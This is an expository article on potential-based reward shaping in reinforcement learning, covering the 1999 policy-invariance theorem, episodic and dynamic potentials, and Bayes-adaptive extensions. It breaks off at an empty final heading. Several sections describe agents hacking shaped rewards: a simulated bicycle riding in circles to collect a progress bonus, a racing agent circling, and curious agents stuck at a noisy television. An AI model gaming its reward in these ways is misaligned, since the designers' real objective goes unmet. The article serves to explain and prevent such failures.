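# Potential-based reward shaping over an agent's internal state, and how far it prevents reward hacking

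## Why extra rewards are added, and how agents exploit them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, according to a rule the designer writes. In many tasks the reward is almost always zero, so designers add further rewards for partial progress or for exploring, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping often speeds up learning, but it sometimes ruins the result, because an agent rewarded for partial progress may learn to collect that reward repeatedly and never finish the task.

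Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if they equal the discounted difference in "potential" between successive states, where potential is a number representing how desirable a state is. They traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that lacked this form. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the idea to potentials that depend on what the agent has experienced and learned as well as on its current state.

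### States, policies and returns

A reinforcement-learning task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and gives the agent a reward r. A policy π specifies the probability of choosing each action in each state.

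The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 leaves only the immediate reward, while values near 1 make the objective farsighted (Yuan, 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). For any γ below 1, the discounted sum of rewards is finite if the rewards are bounded. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state, and a task may have several optimal policies. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

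*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives an example small enough to work by hand. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the fourth, and can move forward or back. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. The state is the position, and the optimal policy is to go forward everywhere. Without discounting (γ = 1), its return from the start is −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. With γ = 0.99, the return is about 94, because the 100 is discounted over three steps.

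### Rewards that come too rarely

An agent moving at random along this strip would soon reach the goal by chance and could then learn from the reward. In larger tasks, chance success is unlikely. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms. It started in the room farthest from the goal and could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal in any trial. A learning algorithm improves a policy by favouring the actions that led to more reward, and when every reward is zero, no action stands out. When the researchers added a bonus for surprising observations, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

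Rewards that are zero nearly everywhere are called sparse. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

The real reward defines the task, and people judge the agent by it. A shaping reward is anything the designer adds to the real reward during training. The agent is trained to maximise the shaped return, which is the discounted sum of both, although the designer cares only about the real part.

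Many shaping rewards encode knowledge of the task. A designer may pay a robot for getting closer to a goal, or for staying near the ball it is learning to dribble. Intrinsic rewards need no such knowledge, because the training program computes them from the agent's own experience or learning. Four types recur in the literature:

- A count-based bonus pays more for states that the agent has visited less often, for example 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits so far. Where there are too many states to count, a learned model of the observations supplies a "pseudo-count".
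- A prediction-error bonus, often known as curiosity, pays for observations that the agent's own model of the environment failed to predict.
- An information-gain bonus pays for a fall in the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works.
- An entropy bonus pays for spreading probability over many actions, so that the policy does not settle too early on one.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone, without any game score, in 48 Atari games. One version of the curious agent still scored higher than a randomly acting one in 75% of them. In Breakout, for instance, it learned to keep the ball up, because the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated the longer the ball stays in play, and losing the last life brings back the familiar opening screen. They suspect that designers lay out games so that novelty and success coincide. Where the two do not coincide,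 the curious agent sometimes did worse than a random one.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Suppose a designer wants the bicycle on Klassen's strip to learn faster and adds 3 to the reward for every forward move that doesn't reach the goal. A forward move now yields 2 and a backward move still yields −1. Riding straight to the goal gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Rocking one step forward and one step back gives 1 per pair of moves, so if the agent keeps doing this without discounting, the total eventually exceeds any fixed sum.

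Whether the bonus does harm depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, rocking forever is worth about 51 and riding to the goal about 103, so the bonus does no harm. At γ = 0.999, rocking is worth about 501 and riding to the goal about 106. The best policy changes from riding to rocking at a discount factor slightly above 0.995, so a designer who tested the bonus only at lower discount factors would have missed the problem.

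*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports a real case of an agent exploiting an added reward. The agent had to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal 1000 metres away. It learned with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) and updates the estimates at each step from the rewards that follow. A beginner that keeps falling over will rarely reach such a distant goal, so the researchers added a reward for riding towards it. In their first experiments, they gave no penalty for riding away from it, and the agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In a passage quoted by Klassen, Randløv and Alstrøm observe that their reinforcement function had rewarded this behaviour.

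If we assume for simplicity that the agent received a fixed bonus for each metre of progress, one lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres would give it the bonus for 40 metres of progress towards a distant goal. The lap would also take it 40 metres back, but without any penalty. Twenty-five laps would therefore earn as much bonus as the entire ride to the goal, and the agent could keep circling to earn more. The learning algorithm worked correctly, since it found a good policy for the rewards it received. The fault was in the bonus, which rewarded progress without penalising retreat.

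Some twenty years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to ride the simulated bicycle to its target without any shaping. How much help a task needs thus depends partly on the learner. Larger tasks can still be difficult for newer algorithms, since the agent that failed in the nine-room maze used PPO, a standard modern method.

### The curious agent and the noisy television

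The bicycle's bonus rewarded movement in a certain direction. Intrinsic rewards fail in a different way. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent directly for its prediction errors. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this soon caused trouble in environments with randomness, and that Schmidhuber's first remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the decrease in prediction error over time instead of the error itself.

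The reason for the trouble is visible in the formula. Burda and colleagues start from a bonus equal to the surprise of a transition,

bonus = −log p(next observation | current observation, action),

where p comes from a model that the agent trains as it goes. (In their experiments they used the squared error of a predicted summary of the next observation, which amounts to the same thing under a simple assumption about the noise.) In an ordinary room the model improves with practice, the surprise shrinks and the agent moves on. A source of pure chance behaves differently. Even a perfect model cannot predict it, and the expected bonus never falls below the entropy of the transition, the amount of randomness in it.

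If a television jumps to one of eight equally likely channels at each press of a button, every press produces a surprise of log 8, about 2.08, no matter how many came before. With γ = 0.99, an agent rewarded for surprise collects a return of about 208 by pressing forever, while a goal with a reward of 1 is worth at most 1. Shrinking the bonus may not be enough to change which the agent prefers. Burda and colleagues scaled curiosity by 0.01 in a set of Atari tests, and at that weight the television would still be worth 2.08, about twice as much as the goal.

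They had not noticed this problem in their game experiments, so they built a case to provoke it. They put a television into the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel to a random one. The agent's control over the channel matters because one of the two curiosity methods they tested filters its observations. It learns to summarise them by guessing, from the views before and after a step, which action the agent took. Such a summary tends to drop whatever the agent cannot influence, so it should leave out a television that flickers by itself, but it keeps one whose channel the agent can change.

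The television drastically slowed learning with both methods, but Burda and colleagues report that some agents, given enough time, still came to reach the goal consistently. Later accounts tend to be more dramatic. For example, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent as "addicted" to the screen. The experiment supports the claim that randomness can severely delay a curious agent. Support for the stronger claim, that staying at the screen can be the best policy for the shaped return, comes from the arithmetic.

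Researchers have since found ways to stop agents from getting stuck at the television in particular settings. Bonuses based on visit counts did so reliably in small grid mazes, but counting is impractical where states rarely repeat. Reversing the bonus to reward accurate predictions doesn't solve the problem either. Lidayan and colleagues point to agents rewarded this way that ended up in front of a blank wall, because every prediction there was correct.

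### Two senses of reward hacking

People use "reward hacking" for two problems, and the theorems on potential-based shaping apply to only one of them. In the narrow sense, which Lidayan and colleagues adopt, an agent hacks its reward when it settles on behaviour that maximises the shaped return but lowers the real return. The circling bicycle is a clear case, because the real reward was sound and the added bonus drew the agent away from it.

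In the broad sense, an agent hacks its reward when it scores well on the reward it was given but does badly at what the designer wanted. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that went in circles instead of finishing the race. The bicycle also went in circles. To tell the two cases apart, we can ask whether the behaviour would still be the best available without the shaping reward. Without the progress bonus, circling earns the bicycle nothing. The racing game had no such bonus to remove, because the fault was in the specified reward itself.

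A proof that shaping preserves the optimal policy takes the real reward as given and compares the best behaviour under the shaped and real returns. If a designer added a perfectly constructed shaping reward to the racing game, the guarantee would hold and the agent would still circle, though it might learn to do so sooner. Dealing with a real reward that is itself wrong is a separate problem with its own literature.

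The narrow definition covers only behavior that the agent settles into. An agent that lingers at the television before learning to reach the goal has lost time, possibly a lot of it, but it has not hacked its reward in this sense.

Designers commonly defend against narrow reward hacking by multiplying the shaping reward by a coefficient and lowering that coefficient until the bad behaviour disappears. Forbes and colleagues object that this may remove the shaping reward's benefit along with its harm, and that in general it does not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. The television example, with its weight of 0.01, illustrates the second point.

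### Where the agent is and what it has learned

The bicycle's progress bonus depends on where the bicycle was and where it is now, while the curious agent's bonus depends on how good its predictions have become, which in turn depends on everything it has seen.

Lidayan and colleagues handle this with the history, the full record of states, actions and real rewards up to step t:

h_t = s₀ a₀ r₁ s₁ a₁ r₂ s₂ … s_t

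The history covers all of training and does not reset when an episode ends. A learning algorithm rarely stores all of it. It may instead keep visit counts, estimates of Q(s, a) or the weights of a neural network, each of which is a summary that leaves out some of the history. The history therefore contains all the information the algorithm could use to choose an action, and a reward that depends on the agent's internal state can always be treated as one that depends on the history.

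Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a grid of cells, one of which is the goal. One measure of how well the agent is doing is its closeness to the goal, defined as the negative of the number of steps between them. Another is the number of different cells it has visited since training began. When the agent steps into a cell next to the goal, its closeness is the same on the hundredth visit as on the first, but the count of visited cells rises only on the first visit. As training continues, the agent has to travel farther from its starting point to raise the count.

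The same step can therefore earn a bonus early in training and nothing later. This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, where the reward for a step depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Forbes and colleagues observe that nearly all intrinsic rewards in the literature fall outside the MDP framework for this reason. The 1999 theorem applies to shaping rewards that can be written as F(s, a, s′), which include the bicycle's bonus but not curiosity.

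## Potentials over the environment's state

Written out, the shaping reward that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed is

F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ(s) is the potential of state s, and γ must be the same discount factor that the agent applies to the real reward. With γ close to 1, a move to a state of higher potential usually earns a bonus, and the move back costs about as much. On Klassen's undiscounted strip, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 would pay the bicycle 3 for each forward move and charge it 3 for each backward one, so rocking would gain it nothing.

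According to the theorem, if a shaping reward has this form, a policy is optimal for the shaped return exactly when it is optimal for the real return, whatever the real rewards and transition probabilities are. For any shaping reward that lacks this form, there is some environment in which adding it changes the optimal policy.

### Why the rewards cancel

Take an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The shaping rewards for its three steps, each discounted by the time it arrives, add up to

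(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + γ²(γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)).

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀) + γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁) + γ³φ(s₃) − γ²φ(s₂).

The potential of s₁ appears twice, once as +γφ(s₁) for arriving and once as −γφ(s₁) for leaving. The potential of s₂ cancels in the same way, which leaves

γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀).

After N steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀). The term that depends on the last state, γᴺφ(s_N), is the boundary term. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, leaving a total of −φ(s₀). The agent is already in s₀ when it makes its first choice, so it can't change this amount. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

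A loop of three states, A, B and C, shows the cancellation. Their potentials are 0, 1 and 2, γ is 0.9, and the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. The table compares potential-based shaping with two similar-looking rewards: a progress bonus of 1 for each step to a higher potential, with no penalty for returning to A, and the difference in potential without the factor γ.

| Step | Discount weight | γφ(s′) − φ(s) | Progress bonus | φ(s′) − φ(s) |
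|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| C to A | 0.81 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Discounted sum of one lap | | 0 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| Discounted sum of endless laps | | 0 | about 7.0 | about 1.03 |

The agent receives the progress bonus on every lap, as in the bicycle example. Leaving out γ also gives the loop a net reward, because the bonuses come early and the penalties come later, when they are discounted more. Practitioners sometimes skip the discount, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). At γ = 0.999 the error is small on a short loop, but the guarantee no longer applies.

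Single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, and so can a whole lap. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem is weaker than the summary people sometimes give, that a loop earns no shaping reward. For example, if we lower all three potentials by 10, to −10, −9 and −8, the rewards for the lap become 1.9, 1.8 and −1, with a discounted sum of 2.71. Endless laps then have a discounted total of 10. An agent that sits still at A receives 1 at every step, which also totals 10, and every other way of behaving from A gives the same total, because −φ(A) is 10. A positive total for a loop is therefore a problem only if it is higher than the total for the alternatives.

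### The shift in action values

The same result follows from the equation that defines the optimal action values, known as the Bellman equation. Klassen sets out this version of the proof. The best achievable value of taking action a in state s is the expected reward for the step plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract φ(s) from both sides. Inside the average, add γφ(s′) and subtract it again, which changes nothing:

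Q(s, a) − φ(s) = E[r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − φ(s′))].

The terms γφ(s′) − φ(s) are the shaping reward. If we write Q′(s, a) for Q(s, a) − φ(s), the line becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[r + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)],

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one solution, so the optimal action values of the shaped task are

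Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − φ(s).

The shift is the same for every action in a given state. If the state's potential is 4, two actions worth 7 and 5 become worth 3 and 1, and the first is still better by 2.

Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, including bad ones. If a policy's shaped return from some state is 0.5 below the best possible, its real return from that state is also exactly 0.5 below the best possible. This matters because training usually stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

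### Good and bad potentials

The theorem leaves the choice of potential open, but the choice affects how quickly the agent learns. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, V(s). With φ = V, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero. The expected shaped reward for the next step is then zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse action, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly.

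A designer who knew V would not need to train the agent, so in practice φ is an estimate of V. Ng, Harada and Russell tested such an estimate on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore advances the agent roughly 0.8 squares, so they set φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential, in effect a deliberately poor estimate. Yuan reproduces the comparison for a ten-by-ten grid and describes the speed-up in learning as significant.

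In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide in this task, since the agent may need to walk away from the goal to fetch a flag. The potential instead rose with each flag collected, by a fifth of the estimated number of steps to the goal. The researchers had enlarged the state to record which flags the agent had, because a potential of the 1999 kind can reflect past events only if the state records them.

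According to the Brown University slides, a bad potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can slow convergence and waste exploration, for example if it rises towards a dead end. An agent with a limited training budget may therefore finish with a worse policy than it would have learned without shaping. The theorem does not rule this out, because it compares the policies available to the agent without predicting which one the agent will have found when training stops.

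### What the necessity half leaves open

In the second half of the theorem, Ng, Harada and Russell claim that the potential-based form is necessary only when the designer makes no further assumptions about the environment. For any shaping reward without that form, there is some environment where it changes the optimal policy. That may not be the designer's environment, so the theorem does not show that every such reward is unsafe.

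The proof in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the role of the environment by counting visits to each state, weighting a visit at step t by γᵗ. Every visit is either the start of the run or an arrival from a previous state. When the shaping rewards are summed over all visits, the potential added by arrivals at a state cancels the potential subtracted by departures from it, leaving only the potentials of the starting states. This cancellation holds for any transition probabilities, whereas the terms of other shaping rewards cancel only for particular ones.

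A bonus that no potential produces can still favour neither of two actions, if the transition probabilities happen to balance it. Suppose a board has three squares, and entering them earns a bonus of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. No potential produces these bonuses, because they depend only on the square the agent enters and not on the one it leaves. From every square, the agent can either play safe, which always takes it to the square worth 1, or gamble, which takes it to the squares worth 0 and 2 with equal probability. Both actions earn an expected bonus of 1, so the bonus favours neither. If gambling instead reaches the square worth 2 with probability 0.6, it earns an expected 1.2 per step, while playing safe still earns 1. The same bonus can then outweigh a real reward that favours playing safe by less than 0.2 per step.

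A designer who already knew the best actions could also penalise all the others, which would preserve the optimal policies without a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Using such a result requires knowledge of the task, but designers add shaping rewards mostly when they lack that knowledge. Potential-based shaping has the advantage of preserving the optimal policies without it.

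### When an episode ends

Most training takes place in episodes that end at a goal, at a failure or at a time limit. The boundary term then no longer shrinks to zero. For an episode of N steps, Grześ derives

shaped return = real return + γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀).

The agent's actions influence where the episode ends, and when, so they can influence γᴺφ(s_N).

For example, an agent might be in a room with two exits. The left exit gives no real reward and has a potential of 3. The right exit gives a real reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, as does the room. With γ = 0.9, the agent earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 for leaving by the left, but only the real reward of 1 for leaving by the right. It learns to take the left exit, even though the shaping reward has the form the theorem requires. In Grześ's example, the two exits have potentials of 1000 and 10 and real rewards of 0 and 100,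 respectively, and the agent prefers the exit with no real reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. Entering the left exit then earns nothing, and the right exit is better again. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but he now shows that this only moves the problem one step back. If a corridor with a potential of 3 leads to the left exit, the agent collects 2.7 for entering the corridor and nothing later cancels it. With a terminal potential of zero, the last step gives a shaping reward of −3, which is −2.7 after discounting and cancels the reward for entering the corridor.

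The 1999 paper partly covered goal states. It left the shaping reward undefined for actions taken in a goal state, which is reasonable because the agent takes no actions there. Grześ notes that the goal's potential is what matters, because it enters the shaping reward for the step that reaches the goal.

Rewards that follow this rule can look wrong. Suppose φ is the negative of the distance to the goal, and the agent stands five steps from the goal at the edge of a pit that ends the episode. Falling in takes the agent from a potential of −5 to a terminal potential of 0, so it receives a shaping reward of +5. But the shaping rewards for walking to the goal also have a discounted sum of 5, so the choice between the two depends only on the real reward. If the designer gave the pit a potential of −5 to make falling less rewarding, falling would earn a shaping reward of only 0.5 at γ = 0.9, and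 the shaping would favor walking to the goal. That preference might be sensible here, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

Giving all terminal states the same nonzero potential works only without discounting. With γ = 1, a common terminal potential of 3 adds 3 to every episode. With γ = 0.9, it adds 2.7 to an episode that ends after one step and about 1.05 to one that ends after ten, which favors finishing sooner. According to Klassen, the theorem also requires every policy in an undiscounted task to eventually reach a final state where no further rewards arrive.

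The rule also explains why a constant reward per step can change the optimal policy in some tasks but not in others. At γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 in every state produces a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step. In a task that never ends, a reward of −1 per step is therefore potential-based shaping and cannot change the optimal policy. In a task with episodes, the same reward favours policies that finish early. The reward on the last step would have to be −10 instead of −1 to keep the optimal policy.

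Grześ requires the final state's potential to be zero when a time limit ends an episode, just as when the agent reaches a goal. The agent may be in any state when time runs out, and that state keeps its normal potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping. If the designer does not set the final potential to zero, the size of the error depends on the episode's length. With γ = 0.99, the boundary term is about 37% of the last state's potential after 100 steps, but less than 0.01% after 1000.

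### Shaping as a choice of initial values

In 2003 Eric Wiewiora showed that, for simple learners, potential-based shaping does the same work as a better initial guess. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a). After each step it computes an error,

error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and moves the estimate for the action it took by a fraction α of that error. Now take two learners that see the same experience. One receives the shaping reward and starts with all its estimates at zero. The other receives only the real reward and starts with every estimate in state s equal to φ(s).

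When the learners move from A to B in the loop above and get no real reward, the shaped learner's error is the shaping reward of 0.9. The other learner has no shaping reward, but its estimates for B start at 1, so its error is also 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. From B to C, the shaped learner's error is 0.8, and the other learner's is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The errors are always equal because both learners add the same potentials, only at different places in the formula. With α = 0.5, the estimate for going from B to C rises from 0 to 0.4 in the shaped learner and from 1 to 1.4 in the other. The updates are identical, so the two tables always differ by exactly φ(s), as Bahrpeyma stresses.

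The two learners also behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates within a state. This is true if they always take the action with the highest estimate, or if they usually take it and otherwise act at random. It is also true if they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a constant, because adding φ(s) to every estimate multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels. A rule that explored whenever the best estimate fell below some fixed number would break the equivalence, because adding φ(s) can move the best estimate across that number.

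Wiewiora notes that the argument extends to Sarsa and related methods. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for arbitrary learning rules or for neural networks. A network cannot simply start with a chosen value in each state, and an update for one state changes its estimates for other states.

Where the equivalence holds, the potential acts as an initial guess at each state's value, which experience gradually corrects. The equivalence also fits the rule that terminal states have a potential of zero. Q-learning fixes the value of a terminal state at zero because no rewards follow, and an initial guess of zero corresponds to a potential of zero.

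Shaping does not help a learner that has no use for a guess at a state's value. Grześ discusses R-max, which builds a model of the environment and computes the best policy for that model exactly. Until R-max has tried an action often enough, it assumes that the action leads to an imaginary state of the highest possible value, so it explores. Potentials over the states it already knows do not affect its behaviour, including how it explores, because exact planning finds the same policy with or without them. Potentials over unknown states do, because R-max's calculation stops there as if the episode had ended. Grześ proves that R-max stays optimistic enough to keep its theoretical guarantees if these potentials are zero or higher and true terminal states have a potential of zero. Earlier work had required the potential of every state to be at least as high as its real value.

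Wiewiora and colleagues also studied potentials φ(s, a) that depend on the action as well as the state. Such a potential shifts each action's value by a different amount, so the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one. The agent must therefore add φ(s, a) back to its value estimate for each action before choosing.

### Potentials that change over time

The potentials described so far stay fixed throughout training. Many designers would rather let the training program revise the potential as it learns more about the task, for example by using the agent's current value estimates. Some researchers had argued that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had settled. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proved that the potential can keep changing forever without altering the optimal policy, provided the training program evaluates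 each potential at the right time.

Write φ_t(s) for the potential of state s at step t. The shaping reward for the step from s_t to s_{t+1} is

F_t = γφ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − φ_t(s_t).

Each state's potential is the one in force when the agent arrived there. The sum over two steps is

(γφ₁(s₁) − φ₀(s₀)) + γ(γφ₂(s₂) − φ₁(s₁)) = γ²φ₂(s₂) − φ₀(s₀).

The agent gains γφ₁(s₁) for arriving in s₁ and loses γφ₁(s₁) for leaving it. The potential of s₁ before or after that visit does not matter, because the sum contains only its value at the time of the visit. Over an endless run with bounded potentials, the shaping rewards add up to −φ₀(s₀), as before. The optimal action values shift by φ_t(s), which is still the same for every action.

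The pairing is easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent goes from A to B and back, with γ = 0.9. The potential of A is always 0. The potential of B is 2 when the agent arrives, but the training program lowers it to 1 while the agent is there. With the correct pairing, the agent receives 1.8 for arriving and −2 for leaving, which discounts to −1.8, so the sum is 0. If the program uses the latest potential on departure, the agent receives only −1 for leaving, which discounts to −0.9, so the sum is 0.9. The agent would gain this much on every trip if the potential fell during each visit and recovered in between. A program that recalculates rewards for stored experience can make the same kind of mistake.

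Bahrpeyma states two conditions that the 2012 derivation assumes. In a task that never ends, a single bound must hold for the potentials of all states at all times. If a potential grew by a factor of 1/γ at every step, the boundary term would never shrink. In an episodic task, the terminal potential must stay fixed, normally at zero, even if the other potentials change.

Initial values cannot reproduce a potential that changes during training, because they are set before training begins. Suppose the potential of B rises from 1 to 3 after training has begun, and the shaped learner and the learner given initial values then both step from A to B for the first time, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The shaped learner's error is larger by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so its estimate for that action rises by 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 more than the other learner's. Its estimates for the other actions in A don't get this increase,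 so the two learners may now rank the actions differently. For a single agent, Devlin and Kudenko expect the disagreement to be temporary, because both learners converge to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

When several agents learn at once, shaping can have a lasting effect on which policies they learn. The multi-agent theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. But a game may have several equilibria, some better than others, and shaping can lead the agents to a different one by changing how they explore. As with a single agent, the potential must be zero at terminal states. Grześ describes a two-agent coordination game in which a large potential at one final state turns a bad outcome into a new equilibrium.

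Devlin and Kudenko's proof compares returns, but a learning algorithm also has to track changing values. The shaped value of an action is Q(s, a) − φ_t(s), which changes whenever the potential does, so a learner that uses a table with one entry for each state and action has to keep revising its estimates. Devlin and Kudenko tested the extreme case, in which the potentials were random numbers that never settled, and report that the guarantees held in their single-agent and multi-agent experiments. Bahrpeyma is more cautious about modern systems, where a neural network has to fit the changing values, and notes that the theorem does not address how such training behaves.

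Bahrpeyma also considers what the potential may depend on. If it follows a timetable fixed in advance, we can treat time as part of the state, and the guarantee holds for the task with this expanded state. If it depends on how often the agent has visited each state, two agents can reach the same state at the same time with different potentials, so state and time no longer determine the reward. The shaping rewards still cancel along each agent's path, but the guarantee holds only for a decision problem whose state includes the visit counts. Bahrpeyma warns against reading it as a guarantee about the original task.

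## Writing a potential over what the agent has learned

Extending the theorem to curiosity and other intrinsic rewards requires a decision problem whose state includes everything the agent has experienced. Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba worked on such problems in 1959, and researchers now call them Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes (BAMDPs). Lidayan and colleagues define potentials over BAMDP states.

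### Learning as part of the problem

An ordinary MDP describes a single environment. An agent that still has to learn does not know which environment it is in, so a BAMDP starts with a prior, p(M), the probability that the agent is in environment M. Lidayan and colleagues use the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. Crawling between the weed and a nearby bush takes one step and gives a reward of −5. In 10% of the possible environments a meal at the bush gives 150, and in the other 90% the bush has nothing to eat. The caterpillar can't tell which kind of environment it is in without taking a bite of the bush.

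As the agent acts, its history h grows, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

p(M | h) ∝ p(h | M) p(M).

The agent gives more probability to environments that make the observed history more likely. Eating the weed has the same result in both of the caterpillar's environments, so the probabilities stay at 10% and 90%. One bite of the bush moves them to 0% and 100%.

The BAMDP has the same actions and discount factor as the underlying environments. Its other parts are new:

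- A state is a pair (s, h), the environment's state together with the history.
- The reward for an action is the average over environments, weighted by the posterior. The caterpillar's first bite of the bush has an expected reward of 0.1 × 150 = 15.
- The transition probabilities are also averages under the posterior, and each transition adds the latest action, reward and state to the history. The first bite leads with probability 0.1 to a state in which the caterpillar knows the bush has food, and with probability 0.9 to one in which it knows the bush is empty.

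This construction turns the agent's ignorance of the environment into ordinary randomness. A policy for the BAMDP chooses an action from the current state and the history, as a learning algorithm does. Q-learning, for example, computes its table of estimates from the history and uses the table to choose an action. Lidayan and colleagues score an algorithm by its expected return while it is learning, averaged over the prior, so mistakes made during learning lower its score. The algorithm with the highest score is Bayes-optimal.

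### Whether to try the bush

With γ = 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. If the caterpillar goes to the bush and finds food, it can stay and collect 150/(1 − 0.95) = 3000. If the bush is empty, the first bite gives nothing, and the caterpillar then crawls back and eats the weed from then on, which is worth

0 − 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420 ≈ 374.

So arriving at the bush without knowing what is there is worth 0.1 × 3000 + 0.9 × 374 ≈ 637. The journey gives a reward of −5 and delays later rewards by one step, so the plan is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600, and the Bayes-optimal caterpillar tries the bush.

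This plan is good only because the caterpillar can change course after the first bite. If it had to decide in advance to stay at the bush whatever it found, the journey would be worth 280, much less than the weed.

A more short-sighted caterpillar, with γ = 0.8, should stay on the weed, because staying is worth 105 and trying the bush is worth about 100.5. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore never finds out whether the bush has food. Lidayan and colleagues note that a Bayes-optimal algorithm explores only when it expects to gain by it, so it may never find the best policy for the environment it is in.

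### The value of information and the value of opportunity

Let V*(s, h) be the best expected return from state s with history h, and let h₀ be the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. Lidayan and colleagues divide this value into two parts:

value of opportunity = V*(s, h₀)

value of information = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth under its initial beliefs. The value of information is the change in that worth due to what the agent has learned. The two parts add up to V*(s, h). For the caterpillar at γ = 0.95, the values are:

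| Position | Knowledge of the bush | Total value | Opportunity | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weed | None | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Bush | None | 637 | 637 | 0 |
| Weed | It is empty | 420 | 600 | −180 |
| Bush | It is empty | 394 | 637 | −243 |
| Weed | It has food | 2845 | 600 | 2245 |
| Bush | It has food | 3000 | 637 | 2363 |

Some values are negative, even though the caterpillar is free to ignore what it knows, because the definition compares its prospects with those under its initial beliefs, which included a 10% chance of a rich bush. Learning that the bush is empty lowers its prospects by this measure, but is still useful because it saves a wasted bite. Averaged over both possible findings, the value of information is positive. At the bush it is 0.1 × 2363 − 0.9 × 243, or about 18. At the weed it is about 62, because knowing there can save a whole wasted journey.

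Information that cannot raise the return has no value under this definition. An agent that has watched the noisy television for an hour has a longer history but the same prospects. Lidayan and colleagues contrast this with an agent that explores a new part of a maze and finds no reward there. They give this information a positive value because the agent has less of the maze left to search. But the caterpillar example shows that the value is positive only if the benefit of a narrower search outweighs the disappointment of finding no reward.

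### What learning algorithms misjudge

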